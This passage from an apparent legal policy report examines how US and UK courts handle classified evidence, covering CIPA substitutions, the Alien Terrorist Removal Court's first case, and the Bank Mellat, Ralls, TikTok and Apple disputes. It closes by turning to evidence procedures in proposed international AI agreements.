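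The Fourth Circuit held that CIPA did not strictly apply, because the dispute was about access to witnesses, but it borrowed the section 6(c) test. It agreed that Moussaoui was entitled to the witnesses' evidence and that the government's statements were inadequate. But it thought that adequate ones were possible, so it cancelled the penalties and explained how to produce them:

- The defence chooses passages from summaries of the reports, which it already has, and the final text keeps their exact words as far as possible.
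- The government can object, or ask for other passages that explain those the defence has chosen. It cannot add incriminating statements merely because the same witness made them.
- The judge compiles the final version, and only the defence may put it before the jury.
- The judge tells the jury how officials obtained the statements, including that the prosecution team had some input.

This method avoids much of what went wrong in Seda's case, because the defence itself looks for the helpful material it will use. The defence still cannot follow up a vague answer, although the court told Brinkema to let Moussaoui submit questions that officials could use at their discretion.

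The Fourth Circuit considered the reports reliable enough because the officials who produced them badly needed accurate information to prevent attacks. That is a good reason to trust what the reports contained, but a weaker reason to think they were complete. The judges noted that officials recorded only information with intelligence value. A witness's statement clearing Moussaoui of something could therefore have gone unrecorded, though the judges thought this unlikely.

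Moussaoui later pleaded guilty to six conspiracy counts, so the jury had to decide only whether he should be executed. At the 2006 sentencing trial, his lawyers gave the jury written substitutions for the testimony of captured al-Qaeda members. The Fourth Circuit upheld his convictions in 2010.

### When the government still refuses

If the judge rejects the government's substitutions, the government can disclose the classified information, or the Attorney General can file a sworn objection. Only the deputy or a designated assistant can file it in the Attorney General's place. Once the objection is filed, section 6(e) requires the judge to forbid the defence from using the information, without asking whether the objection is justified.

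The judge must also dismiss the case unless dismissal would not serve the interests of justice. If it would not, the judge can choose another remedy, such as dropping some of the charges, deciding a disputed point against the government or excluding a witness's testimony. If the secret recording places the defendant in Leeds, for example, the judge might rule that the defendant did not attend the Istanbul meeting and let the trial continue on an unrelated fraud charge.

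The US government, unlike the Home Secretary in SIAC, can lose its whole case even when it is right that disclosure would be dangerous. In *Moussaoui*, the Fourth Circuit stressed that this loss is not a punishment and that the government had acted properly in protecting its secrets.

Section 7 lets the government appeal before any penalty takes effect. If it loses, it can still withdraw its objection and disclose the secret. Before trial, the government has 14 days to appeal, and the trial waits for the result. During a trial, the judge adjourns, and the appeals court must hear the appeal within four days and decide it within another four. Section 7 gives the defendant no such right, so a defendant who receives a poor summary usually has to wait until after a conviction to appeal, as Seda did.

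Fernandez's case was an unusual test of these rules because his prosecutor, Lawrence Walsh, was independent of the Justice Department. Attorney General Dick Thornburgh tried to appeal Hilton's rulings himself. An appeals panel held that this would undermine Walsh's independence and that Thornburgh could only file an objection, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conflict Over Secrecy Issues Postpones Iran-Contra Trial*. He filed one in November 1989, and the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that no Attorney General had stopped a trial this way since Congress passed CIPA.

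Hilton dismissed all the charges with prejudice, according to the Fourth Circuit's opinion on Walsh's appeal, so prosecutors could not bring them again. Walsh complained that the classified information consisted of "fictional secrets" that the press had already published. Time remarked that a cynic might suspect one arm of the government of protecting another. Hilton had to accept Thornburgh's objection, so he could not decide whether the secrets were real.

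The threat of dismissal encourages disclosure only if the official guarding the secret also wants the prosecution to succeed. This is usually true when the Attorney General is responsible for both the secret and the prosecution. Here Walsh would lose the prosecution if Thornburgh withheld the secrets, so Thornburgh had less reason to disclose them.

The number of dismissals also understates how much secrecy hinders prosecutors. According to the Congressional Research Service, officials in many cases decide not to bring charges. When the Justice Department drops a case because secrets might come out, CIPA requires it to record its reasons and report the decision to congressional committees.

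### The silent witness rule

A prosecutor may be willing to show a secret document to the defendant and the jury but not to the public. Under the silent witness rule, the judge, the lawyers, the defendant and the jurors have the document in front of them, and the witness refers to it in code. The public might hear only that "Person X" met an official from "Country B". Judges developed this practice, which is not part of CIPA.

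Using a code for classified details in court can make a defence hard to follow. If the defendant wants to show that newspapers had already published the supposed secret, for example, the lawyer cannot read the article aloud beside the document, and the jurors have to keep translating the code.

In *United States v. Rosen* (2007), two men stood accused of conspiring to pass national defence information to people with no right to it. Prosecutors wanted to use the rule extensively. As Reagan explains, the judge refused, because this would have impaired both their defence and their right to a public trial. He allowed the rule only if the government could show four things:

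- There is an overriding reason to close part of the trial.
- The closure goes no further than necessary.
- No reasonable alternative exists.
- The defendants have substantially the same ability to defend themselves as they would if the evidence were public.

The Fourth Circuit set a firmer limit in *United States v. Abu Ali* (2008). The jurors had used the full version of a classified document, but the defendant and his uncleared lawyers had received only a redacted one. The court held that the government could not "hide the evidence from the defendant, but give it to the jury". It could instead declassify the document, offer an effective substitution or not use it at all.

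Showing the jury a document that Abu Ali had not seen in full violated his right to confront the evidence, but the court thought the error had not affected the verdict and upheld his conviction. It left open whether the silent witness rule would have been proper if he had seen the full document. A British closed hearing allows roughly what the court prohibited, except that a judge, not a jury, relies on the hidden evidence.

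The rule against hidden evidence does not always cover a witness's name. In Sterling's case, the Fourth Circuit let CIA witnesses testify behind screens under false names, but it allowed his lawyers to know who they were, since Sterling might know some of them and the names could help him prepare his defence. In another case, a different appeals court let two Israeli officers testify for the prosecution without the defence ever learning their names. The court accepted that the officers would be in danger if named, and noted that the defence had more than 20 volumes of the material behind one officer's expert opinion. The lawyers could question him at length about that material, but without his name they could not look into his past.

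### Judges who have to guess what the defence needs

The main criticism of CIPA is that judges make decisions about discovery in secret. A judge who reads a classified file alone knows the defence case only in outline and has to guess what would help the defendant. The Ninth Circuit accepted that defence lawyers, who know their client's interests best, must challenge these decisions "in a vacuum". In *United States v. Amawi* (2012), another appeals court said that judges had to place themselves "in the shoes of defense counsel".

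It is hard to recognise which classified evidence would help the defence without having talked to the client. If a man accused of attending a meeting in Istanbul was in hospital in Leeds at the time, a passing reference to his admission in an intelligence report could prove his innocence. A judge who does not know he was ill may see no reason to disclose that reference.

The judge also depends on the government for an accurate account. After the Fourth Circuit's first decision in *Moussaoui*, in April 2004, prosecutors wrote to the court to "clarify certain factual matters" and disclosed that members of the prosecution team had supplied information in connection with the witnesses' questioning. The judges were concerned that this might have made the statements less reliable and asked why nobody had told them earlier. They eventually found that it had not been unfair to Moussaoui, but issued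 an amended opinion requiring that the jury be told about it.

The U.S. Department of Justice maintains that CIPA changes the procedure without reducing defendants' rights. It points out that the ordinary rules of criminal procedure already let a judge restrict discovery after reading one side's reasons in private. A practical reason for excluding the defence is that showing it a document so that it could argue for access would disclose the secret. The courts accept ex parte review, and the Ninth Circuit described Seda's general challenge to it as "a battle already lost".

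Judges can reduce the guesswork. In Libby's case, the judge let the defence explain privately what it needed, so that he could look for it in the government's classified submissions. At an earlier stage of the *Salah* prosecution, the judge heard secret evidence about the Israeli officers' credibility without the defence present. Because the defence could not answer that evidence, she drew inferences from it only against the government.

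These measures help but are not always enough. Seda's lawyers had also given the judge a private outline of their defence, and he still approved a summary that left out facts helpful to Seda. The Ninth Circuit did not correct the mistake until three years after the lawyers objected. Nobody outside the government can know how many similar mistakes go unnoticed.

The government has a stronger argument for withholding material from the defendant than from defense lawyers it has already cleared. Seda's cleared lawyers asked to read the government's classified appeal papers, and the Ninth Circuit refused. In Libby's case, by contrast, the government could submit material ex parte only if it explained why even his cleared lawyers could not see it. If courts required that explanation more widely, judges would have to guess less often, though a lawyer could still reveal something by accident.

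The Congressional Research Service describes a different proposal, a bill that would have required a declaration from the Attorney General whenever the government wanted to limit a defendant's access to classified information. Such a declaration might discourage unnecessary secrecy, but the judge would not learn from it what the defence needed to find.

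## The US removal court that can end a case over a poor summary

A US judge can order someone deported on evidence kept secret from them, although a jury could not convict them on it. Congress created the Alien Terrorist Removal Court in 1996 to hear deportation cases that depend on classified evidence, which makes it the nearest American counterpart to SIAC. The government first used it in July 2026. Unlike SIAC, the court must normally end a case if the government cannot give the person an adequate summary of the secret evidence.

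Congress created the court for two main reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Alien Terrorist Removal Court* (2026). Lawmakers believed that suspected terrorists were using the ordinary deportation process to delay their removal. They also wanted the government to be able to use classified evidence without damaging its intelligence-sharing with other countries.

The Chief Justice of the United States chooses five serving federal judges for the court, each for a five-year term. The law professor Steve Vladeck (2026) notes in *The Alien Terrorist Removal Court's First Case* that all five current members also sit on the court that approves intelligence surveillance in secret. Joan Ericksen, the chief judge, wrote in *Message from Chief Judge Joan N. Ericksen* that 20 judges had served on the court, and nearly all of them never had a case.

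### From the sealed application to the public hearing

The U.S. Code's *Alien Terrorist Removal Procedures* (2023) requires the Attorney General to have classified information that a non-citizen is an "alien terrorist". According to Just Security's *How the Alien Terrorist Removal Court Could Be Good for the U.S* (2026), the term can also cover someone who gave a terrorist organisation housing or money, and sometimes the spouse or child of a person involved in terrorism.

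The government files its application under seal, and one judge considers it ex parte, without the other side present. The judge must grant it if there is probable cause to believe that the person is an alien terrorist in the United States and that using the ordinary deportation process would put national security at risk. If the judge refuses, the government can appeal, again ex parte.

Once the judge grants the application, the Alien Terrorist Removal Court's rules require the government to give the person notice of a hearing and a copy of the order without its classified parts. The hearing is public, and the person can attend with a lawyer, at public expense if necessary, introduce evidence and cross-examine witnesses. But the judge examines the classified evidence, and can hear argument about it, ex parte. The ordinary rules of evidence do not apply, and the person cannot have evidence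 excluded because officials obtained it unlawfully.

The government must prove that the person is more likely than not an alien terrorist. Ordinary immigration courts require stronger proof, but in SIAC, which only reviews the Home Secretary's assessment of the danger, a real possibility may be enough. If the whole case against a man is that he met a terrorist recruiter in Istanbul, and the judge thinks he probably did not, the government loses in the American court but might still win in SIAC.

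SIAC has more power than the American court over what happens to the person afterwards, because it decides whether deportation would breach their human rights. The American judge cannot grant asylum or most other protection from removal. Human Rights Watch's *US Activates Long Unused Deportation Court* (2026) reports that the Attorney General, not the court, decides whether the person would face torture in the receiving country.

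### The summary and the exception

The government must write an unclassified summary of the secret evidence and submit it to the judge, who has 15 days to approve it. The summary must be "sufficient to enable the alien to prepare a defense". If it is not, the government has 15 days to correct it. If the judge does not approve the revised version within another 15 days, the case normally ends.

A CIPA substitution must leave a defendant about as able to mount a defence as the original document would. The removal court's test is easier for the government to meet, because a summary can be enough to prepare a defence and still omit a lot that would help. The test is closer to what British judges required for control orders, a minimum gist that people facing deportation in SIAC do not get.

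In the Istanbul example, the government could add the city and the month to a summary the judge had rejected as too vague. If that would expose the informer, the government would have to drop the case or persuade the judge to continue without a summary. The government can immediately appeal a ruling on the summary, but the person has to wait until the judge has decided the case.

When Congress passed the law in April 1996, a second inadequate summary always ended the hearing. Congress added an exception that September. The hearing now continues without a summary if the judge finds both of the following:

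- The person's continued presence in the United States would likely cause serious and irreparable harm to national security, or death or serious injury to someone.
- Providing the summary would likely cause harm of the same kind.

The second finding presumably refers to a summary detailed enough to pass the test, because the government is supposed to submit only summaries that are safe to disclose. If the judge makes both findings, the government tells the person that no summary is possible, and the judge can still rely on the classified evidence.

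These findings are harder to justify than a decision in SIAC that disclosure would be "contrary to the public interest". But the judge has to assess how dangerous the person is from evidence the person has had no chance to answer. A false report that someone is planning a bombing would support the first finding better than a true report that they once gave a terrorist group some money. The exception is therefore most likely to apply when the allegation is most serious, which is also when a mistake would do the person the most harm. In *AF (No 3)*, the House of Lords refused to make a similar exception for cases that seemed overwhelming.

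### The special attorney

If the case continues without a summary and the person is a lawful permanent resident (green card holder), the judge must appoint a special attorney from a panel of security-cleared lawyers. The special attorney reads the classified evidence and challenges its truth in a closed hearing, much as a British special advocate does.

A special attorney who reveals the classified information to the person, or to the person's other lawyers, faces a fine, between 10 and 25 years in prison, or both. Vladeck reads this to mean that the special attorney cannot consult the person at all. The statute forbids only disclosure, so it may permit some questions, but a lawyer who risks at least 10 years in prison if a question reveals classified information would probably not ask any. A British special advocate can ask the court to approve a question first, but the American statute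 provides no procedure for this.

The special attorney also arrives late. British special advocates argue from the start about what the government can safely disclose, but the US statute provides a special attorney only after the judge has rejected the summary twice. Until then, it provides no one on the person's side who has read the classified evidence and can point out that the summary is slanted or incomplete. The judge has to notice such flaws alone, and in Pirouz Sedaghaty's criminal case the trial judge approved a summary that left out facts helpful to the defense.

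Permanent residents who receive no summary also get a stronger appeal. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., automatically reviews any removal order against them unless they waive this, and it considers the facts afresh. In other cases it accepts the first judge's findings unless they are clearly wrong. By reviewing the facts itself, the court should catch some misreadings of the secret file, but not mistakes that only the person could have pointed out.

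Non-citizens who are not permanent residents get neither a special attorney nor a fresh review of the facts. Vladeck thinks the strongest constitutional objection would come from those with substantial lawful ties to the United States. In his view, the Constitution gives them substantial rights to a fair process, but nobody would challenge the secret evidence for them.

### The case of Nazira Haji Zada

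The government filed its first application on 15 July 2026. Ericksen heard its lawyers in private the next day and asked how the person's alleged actions fitted the legal provisions they relied on. She concluded from their answers that the government "could benefit from the opportunity for more thoughtful consideration", and told it to provide more. It filed a supplement, and she granted the application. This suggests she took the first stage seriously, although she had heard only the government's side.

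On 28 July the FBI arrested Nazira Haji Zada, a 47-year-old Afghan, in Fort Worth, Texas. She had been a permanent resident since 2018, and her husband had worked at Bagram, the main US air base in Afghanistan. According to NPR's *Alien Terrorist Removal Court deports legal US resident to Afghanistan* (2026), the government alleged that she had pledged loyalty to the Islamic State group and supported her son and son-in-law's plan for a mass shooting on Election Day 2024. Both men had pleaded guilty to criminal charges, and her son was serving 15 years in prison. Prosecutors never charged Haji Zada with a crime, according to Nate Raymond's Reuters article *Afghan woman deported from US in first use of secretive terrorism court* (2026).

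The first public hearing took place in Washington on 30 July. Peter Beck (2026), in *Dispatch*, reports that Ericksen asked the government's lead lawyer, Hayden O'Byrne, to explain the allegations in plain English. O'Byrne twice said little more than that Haji Zada was an alien terrorist. When she asked again, he read out an unclassified summary that the court had published the night before. Beck thought the summary did not make clear how Haji Zada had supported the plot.

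Court documents cited by NPR gave more detail, including allegations that the family had raised money for the attack by selling two vehicles, furniture and computers, and that Haji Zada had signed a contract to sell their home. She could have answered these allegations by explaining why the family was selling its belongings. The claim that she had pledged loyalty to the group would have been harder to answer unless she knew when, where or to whom.

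Ericksen told the government to submit a summary for her to rule on, and said the case would end if she found it inadequate, unless the government won an appeal. She planned to handle the classified evidence much as a court would under CIPA, and expected the government to give a specific reason for protecting each item.

One of Haji Zada's lawyers, Matthew Farley, said the government did not intend to show them the classified evidence. Ericksen said she would presume they could see it once they had security clearances, and would need a "pretty strong reason" to change her mind. O'Byrne cited the exception that lets a case continue without a summary, and Ericksen asked for written arguments.

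The statute gives some support to both positions. It expressly gives access to the classified evidence only to a special attorney, and only when there is no summary. But the clause restricting what people may learn about that evidence mentions "the alien" and "the public", not the alien's lawyers. If Ericksen had kept to her presumption, lawyers who could still talk to their client could have compared the summary with the evidence behind it, making the procedure much fairer than the statute requires.

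Farley also asked Ericksen to dismiss the case and release Haji Zada. He said the government was using the court to avoid the higher standard of proof in a criminal trial, and that the summary was only a few paragraphs long. Ericksen refused to release Haji Zada and left the constitutional arguments for later. O'Byrne offered the defence 177 pages of evidence. In their *Request for Public Filing* (2026), Haji Zada's lawyers complained that the government had marked all its electronic disclosure "confidential", so they needed the court's permission to quote it in public filings.

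Ericksen had planned a detention hearing for 11 August but cancelled it the day before. On 17 August, in her *Order to Confer* (2026), she set a release hearing for 27 August and said she would consider the constitutional challenges separately, after both sides had time to write their arguments. She also noted that no court agency seemed to have legal power to supervise Haji Zada if she were released, and asked the lawyers whether any other agency could.

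Three days later Haji Zada gave up her right to challenge the case, conceded that she was an alien terrorist and agreed to deportation. Ericksen ordered her removal the same day. A public order issued that day, *Order Continuing Release Hearing* (2026), said only that the hearing was postponed at the parties' request. The public learned of the agreement on 11 September, when the court unsealed the documents and the Justice Department announced that it had deported Haji Zada.

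### What her consent left undecided

Haji Zada's lawyers said her consent did not endorse the court's legitimacy. They called withholding the evidence from permanent residents and their lawyers "a plain violation of due process" and predicted that judges would strike the court down as soon as someone asked them to rule on it. Attorney General Todd Blanche called the case "a win for national security and the rule of law".

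The lawyers' prediction is plausible. Human Rights Watch points out that US courts have repeatedly found that secret evidence in deportation cases violates due process. But this court had never been used, so those rulings were about other proceedings and do not settle whether its summary rule and special attorney are enough to satisfy due process.

Some critics of the Trump administration's immigration policies also see advantages in the court. Just Security's article argues that it may treat people more fairly than ordinary immigration courts, because its judges have lifetime appointments and do not work for the Attorney General. Vladeck agrees that the judges' independence matters, but still wants Congress to abolish or substantially reform the court. Independence lets a judge reject a weak case, as Ericksen nearly did at the start, but it does not make up for hearing only one side.

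No judge in Haji Zada's case decided whether the summary was adequate, whether the defence lawyers could see the classified evidence, or whether the court was constitutional. Ericksen found probable cause after hearing only the government, and she ordered the removal because Haji Zada agreed to it.

The concession is also hard to interpret. Haji Zada may have done what the government alleged and expected to lose. But someone who cannot see the evidence may also concede a false allegation, because they cannot tell how strong the case is. She had been in custody for more than three weeks with no certainty of release, and the agreement barred the government from using her admission in criminal proceedings. The government obtained the deportation without having to show that its summary was good enough. The rule on poor summaries can end a case only if the person contests the case until the judge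 applies the rule, and Haji Zada would probably have had to do that from jail.

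## When the accused is a company or a state-owned bank

A state accused of breaking an AI agreement would have its own records, technical staff and lawyers, unlike most people in closed cases. The closest domestic cases concern companies and banks, some with ties to foreign governments. A bank can look up what it did on a particular day, while an individual may have to rely on memory. But judges have decided most of these cases on grounds that had little to do with the organisation's records.

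### Bank Mellat and the 20-minute closed hearing

In October 2009 the Treasury ordered the whole UK financial sector to stop doing business with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank with about 1,800 branches and nearly 20 million customers. The NLJ report *Iran bank wins sanctions case* describes it as Iran's largest private bank. The Treasury said the bank had connections with Iran's nuclear and ballistic missile programmes (UK Human Rights Blog, 2013). The order lasted a year. The bank estimated it was losing about $25 million a year in revenue, and it could not withdraw €183 million from its part-owned subsidiary in London.

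The UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No. 1)* (2013) explains how the courts used the secret evidence. The bank challenged the Treasury's order under the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008, which allows closed hearings. In June 2010 Mr Justice Mitting upheld the order in an open judgment and a much shorter closed one. The open judgment referred to the closed one twice, each time about a former customer of the bank. He found that one, Novin, had channelled money for Iran's atomic energy organisation, and that the other, Doostan International, had played a part in the nuclear weapons programme. For reasons he kept closed, he was not satisfied that Doostan's managing director had "made a full disclosure". The bank could ask Doostan for a better explanation, but could not say which part of the first one the judge had doubted.

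The Court of Appeal also ruled against the bank, after a short closed hearing that it found no need to mention in its reasons. In March 2013 nine justices of the Supreme Court heard the bank's final appeal, and the Treasury asked them to read Mitting's closed judgment.

The Supreme Court first had to decide whether it could hold a closed hearing. The 2008 Act provided for closed hearings in the lower courts but did not mention the Supreme Court. Six justices thought that a court that could hear appeals from "any" judgment of the Court of Appeal must be able to read the secret parts of those judgments. The other three disagreed. Lord Hope, one of the three, relied on *Al Rawi*, in which the court had said that only Parliament could introduce closed procedures. He thought that Parliament had never considered whether to allow them in the Supreme Court.

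The justices then had to decide whether they needed to read the closed judgment. The Treasury's barrister told them, on his client's instructions, that it could affect the result. The bank's lawyers and the special advocates both opposed a closed hearing. The justices were also sceptical, because the bank did not dispute either of the findings that Mitting had supported with closed reasons. But they were considering ruling against the Treasury, and some worried that doing so would be unfair unless they had read everything the Treasury relied on. A bare majority agreed to a closed hearing, which lasted about 20 minutes.

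Lord Neuberger, who had voted for the closed hearing, wrote afterwards that "there was no point in our seeing the closed judgment". It added some evidence for conclusions already in the open judgment, but nothing that could have affected the outcome.

He also explained why judges find such requests hard to refuse. A court can rarely be sure that a secret document is irrelevant without reading it, and reading it starts a closed procedure. He therefore made the government's lawyers largely responsible for advising their client whether the request is proper, and said they should be able to justify it in open court. He said trial judges should identify every conclusion in an open judgment that rests partly on closed material. He also suggested that lawyers could sometimes argue about a secret document in open court by referring to it indirectly, while the excluded party's lawyers stayed in the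 room.

Bank Mellat won its appeal. The court found the order irrational and disproportionate, mainly because it singled out one Iranian bank. It also found the procedure unfair, because the Treasury had not given the bank a chance to respond before making the order. The bank could make both arguments without disproving the secret evidence, because its lawyers could compare its treatment with that of other Iranian banks and knew that the Treasury had not consulted it.

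### What Bank Mellat needed to know about the later orders

The Treasury made new orders in 2011 and 2012 that covered every Iranian bank, so Bank Mellat could no longer complain that it had been singled out. The bank challenged these orders too, and the Treasury again relied partly on closed material. The Court of Appeal's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury* (2015) dealt with how much the Treasury had to tell the bank.

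Steven Kovats, for the Treasury, argued that the right to a minimum gist applied only when someone's liberty or something equally fundamental was at stake. Lord Justice Richards replied that limits on doing business "can be as serious for a bank as restrictions on personal liberty" are for an individual. The bank was therefore entitled to enough detail to refute the main allegations as far as possible, not merely deny them.

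The Treasury had provided gists, but they mostly described Iranian banking in general. They said, for instance, that Iranian banks managed accounts for front companies and hid their connections with Iran. Only two examples were more specific:

- In early 2011 Iran's atomic energy organisation ordered a payment of tens of millions of euros, which went from Bank Mellat in Tehran to Bank Tejarat and then to an account held for a Tejarat subsidiary.
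- In 2010 and 2011 Energy Novin, a subsidiary of the same organisation, held Iranian and foreign currency with Bank Mellat and four other banks.

Bank Mellat said it could not identify what either example referred to. Even a bank with computerised accounts could have this difficulty. Suppose it searched for every transfer to Bank Tejarat of between €10 million and €99 million in the first four months of 2011, and found 60. If the atomic energy organisation had paid through a front company, its name might not appear on any of them. With the exact date and amount, the bank could find the right file and perhaps show that the money was for hospital equipment.

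The exact date and amount might also reveal how British intelligence knew about the payment. If only a few employees had handled it, the bank could check who had opened the file. A suspect under a control order might guess who informed on him, but an organisation can investigate the leak using its access logs and personnel records. An organisation's records therefore help it answer an allegation, but also give the government a stronger reason to keep the allegation vague.

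Mr Justice Ouseley, the High Court judge who had decided that the gists were sufficient, thought the distinction between an allegation and the evidence for it was at times "wholly illusory". If the allegation is that a particular payment took place, giving enough detail to identify the payment also discloses much of the evidence.

The Court of Appeal overruled him and held that the bank needed more information. It put its detailed reasons in a closed judgment, but its open judgment held that if the Treasury relied on specific allegations about other Iranian banks, Bank Mellat was entitled to enough information about those too, even if it was unlikely to be able to answer them. As with control orders, harm to national security did not remove the right to a gist, but the Treasury could avoid giving one if it stopped relying on the material.

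In July 2017, more than four years after the second order had ended, the High Court heard further argument about what the Treasury could withhold.

### The American right to see the unclassified evidence

In the United States, a company can also lose its business or assets partly on secret grounds. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought several wind farm projects in Oregon, near an area the US Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments that reviews foreign purchases for security risks, objected to the purchase. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the projects.

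The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held in 2014 that President Obama had taken property from Ralls without due process. The government had to give Ralls the unclassified evidence behind the order and a chance to respond (Justia, *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments*, 2014). The court did not entitle Ralls to the classified evidence or decide whether its wind farms were a threat.

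Under this rule, the government gave Ralls a large amount of unclassified material when the case went back to the lower court and withheld only parts of two documents under executive privilege, according to Mondaq's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*. Ralls had received none of the unclassified material before the President made his decision.

But a right to see unclassified evidence helps little if the important evidence is classified. The Ninth Circuit had considered this problem in *Al Haramain v Treasury* (2012), which concerned the Oregon charity that Pirouz Sedaghaty helped run. The US Treasury had frozen the charity's assets, partly on classified evidence. The judges accepted that the Treasury could use such evidence, but held that it should have given the charity proper reasons and considered ways to reduce the unfairness, such as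 an unclassified summary or access for a lawyer with a security clearance. The charity still lost, because the judges thought better procedures would not have changed the result.

The House of Lords had rejected this reasoning in *AF (No 3)*, but the question there was somewhat different, because the American judges were deciding whether to undo a decision that had already been made.

### TikTok and the classified filings

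In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance, the Chinese company that owned TikTok, to sell the app or lose access to the American market. TikTok challenged the law, and the government filed classified evidence to defend it, giving TikTok only a redacted version. TikTok tried to stop the court from using this evidence. Lawfare reports that TikTok also proposed an alternative, in which the court would appoint a special master, an independent person who could reduce the disadvantage to TikTok of not seeing the full evidence.

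The D.C. Circuit (2024), which had also decided *Ralls*, avoided the problem by relying only on the public filings. It upheld the law and dismissed the request for a special master as moot. The US Supreme Court affirmed in January 2025, also without relying on the classified evidence.

The government could win without its classified evidence partly because it had to prove little. It acknowledged having no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. The judges accepted the government's prediction that TikTok would try to comply if China asked, and gave "great weight" to its informed judgment.

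This also limited how much TikTok's own records and experts could help it. TikTok had offered to let the technology company Oracle review its source code, and its witness explained how Oracle could do this efficiently. The government replied that Oracle might miss things, and that China could influence the app through commercial features even if someone checked every line of code. The judges treated this as a disagreement about judgment, not fact, and said the result would have been the same even if they had accepted TikTok's version of every disputed fact. TikTok knew more about its software than the government did, but the case depended on how the company might behave under future pressure.

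Being an organisation seems to have counted against TikTok on one factual question. The government openly alleged that ByteDance and TikTok had manipulated content at China's direction and had acted on Chinese demands to censor content outside China. TikTok never squarely denied this, and the judges called its silence "striking". Courts may expect a company to know what it has done, so they can draw conclusions from its failure to answer. That seems fair when the allegation is public and reasonably clear, as it was here. It would be unfair if the company had been given only a vague gist, because it might not know what to deny.

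### Apple and the three levels of hearing

Apple already knows the secret at issue in its dispute with the British government. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to help with investigations. From February 2025, newspapers reported that Apple had received a notice requiring it to keep access to users' data in decrypted form. Apple challenged the notice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. Liberty, Privacy International and two individuals brought their own claim, and the tribunal calls these four claimants "the NGOs".

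At first the government wanted even the existence of Apple's claim kept secret. The tribunal rejected this in April 2025 and named Apple, but did not confirm that there was a notice. It later dismissed the claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a new one in July 2026. In September the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) held a hearing on whether it could publicly confirm the notice, and if so, whether it could reveal what the notice said. It divided the hearing into three parts:

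| Part of the hearing | Who could take part | Whose interests counsel to the tribunal supported |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The government, Apple, the NGOs and the public | Nobody was excluded |
| Private | The government and Apple | The NGOs |
| Closed | The government only | Apple and the NGOs |

The private part is an unusual middle level that let Apple's own lawyers argue about material the government would not show to the NGOs. An ordinary closed procedure would have treated Apple and the NGOs alike, even though Apple could read the notice and the NGOs could not. The private material included the main government witness statement, in which a Home Office official explained why disclosure would be harmful. Apple could therefore answer the statement directly, while the NGOs depended on someone else to do so.

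That person was Jason Beer KC, counsel to the tribunal. The tribunal instructs its own counsel, so the government does not appoint the lawyer who argues for the people it wants to exclude. But Beer was not there solely for the excluded parties, and in the closed part he had to support two of them at once. This probably caused little difficulty, because Apple and the NGOs both wanted the notice confirmed. It could cause more when the tribunal considers what the notice says, if the NGOs want details published that Apple would prefer to keep private.

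The tribunal issued separate open, private and closed judgments on 19 November 2026. It confirmed that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice" (Martin 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). The government had argued that it must be able to neither confirm nor deny such notices, but the judges held that it had failed to show that confirming this one would damage national security.

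The judges relied largely on the government's own conduct. Newspapers had quoted Home Office sources and senior officials, and the judges inferred that the government had authorised the briefings. The government had also allowed Apple to brief members of the US administration. The tribunal held that anyone with even a passing interest in the subject already knew about the notice, according to *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case* (Crane, 2026), a note from barristers' chambers whose members acted on both sides.

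The ruling left much of the case secret because the tribunal agreed that publishing the notice's content and all the evidence would damage national security. After the parties have exchanged evidence, the tribunal will decide which details can be released, according to the news article *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). It has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful, and the parties expect a hearing on that in the first half of 2027. Unless the tribunal releases more before then, the NGOs will have to argue their case without having read the notice.

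Apple's knowledge of the notice only partly explains this result. Much of the most useful evidence was newspaper articles and public statements, including a post by the US Director of National Intelligence that had more than three million views. The NGOs could collect these as easily as Apple could. The excluded parties could therefore support their own case without seeing the secret, as they can when a special advocate argues that an item is already public.

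### Whether organisations answer secret evidence better

These cases give little direct evidence that organisations are better than individuals at refuting allegations they cannot see. Bank Mellat's 2013 victory did not depend on its accounts, and Apple was not accused of anything. Ralls won only the right to respond, and TikTok lost on public evidence. The clearest example of someone answering a security allegation with facts is still AF, an individual. In its open case, the government named the people he had links with, so he was able to show that the links were innocent.

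Organisations seem better able than individuals to keep litigating. Bank Mellat was still in court in 2017 over an order made in 2011. After its first claim ended, Apple brought a second, with four barristers representing it. Nazira Haji Zada, who was in jail, gave up her case in the American removal court about three weeks after her arrest. A company cannot be locked up while it waits for a better gist, and it can usually afford lawyers to keep asking for one.

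Waiting for a ruling can still harm the accused. The 2009 order against Bank Mellat had expired long before the Supreme Court struck it down, and other banks had taken over important relationships. In his 2013 judgment on the order, Lord Sumption warned that in some cases the damage to a bank's reputation might be irreversible even if the bank won.

A large organisation also faces difficulties that an individual does not. Someone accused of attending a meeting knows whether they were there, but a bank's directors may not know what a branch manager did for a customer, and the customer may have lied to the manager. Finding out can require cooperation from other companies or from a foreign government that has its own reasons for secrecy. The special advocate, who has read the file, may not be able to tell the organisation where to look.

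Even when the organisation finds a relevant record, the judge has to decide whether to believe it. A man accused of meeting a terrorist recruiter in Istanbul can produce a discharge letter from a hospital in Leeds, which has no stake in the case. A bank accused of helping a nuclear programme will often have to rely on records it wrote and stored itself. If the government says the bank hides its customers' identities, an entry labelling a payment "hospital equipment" may not persuade the judge unless the hospital confirms it.

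## Which devices could work between states in an AI dispute

The government accepts the result when the Home Secretary loses a closed case, but a state that accuses a rival of breaking an AI agreement might not accept losing. The accused state also has an intelligence service that can try to find whoever informed on it. Some of the domestic devices could still work between states, but most need changes and one is unsuitable.

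### What proposed AI agreements say about evidence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty that illustrates what governments could sign. The treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train an AI model and require states to declare all but their smallest clusters of AI chips.

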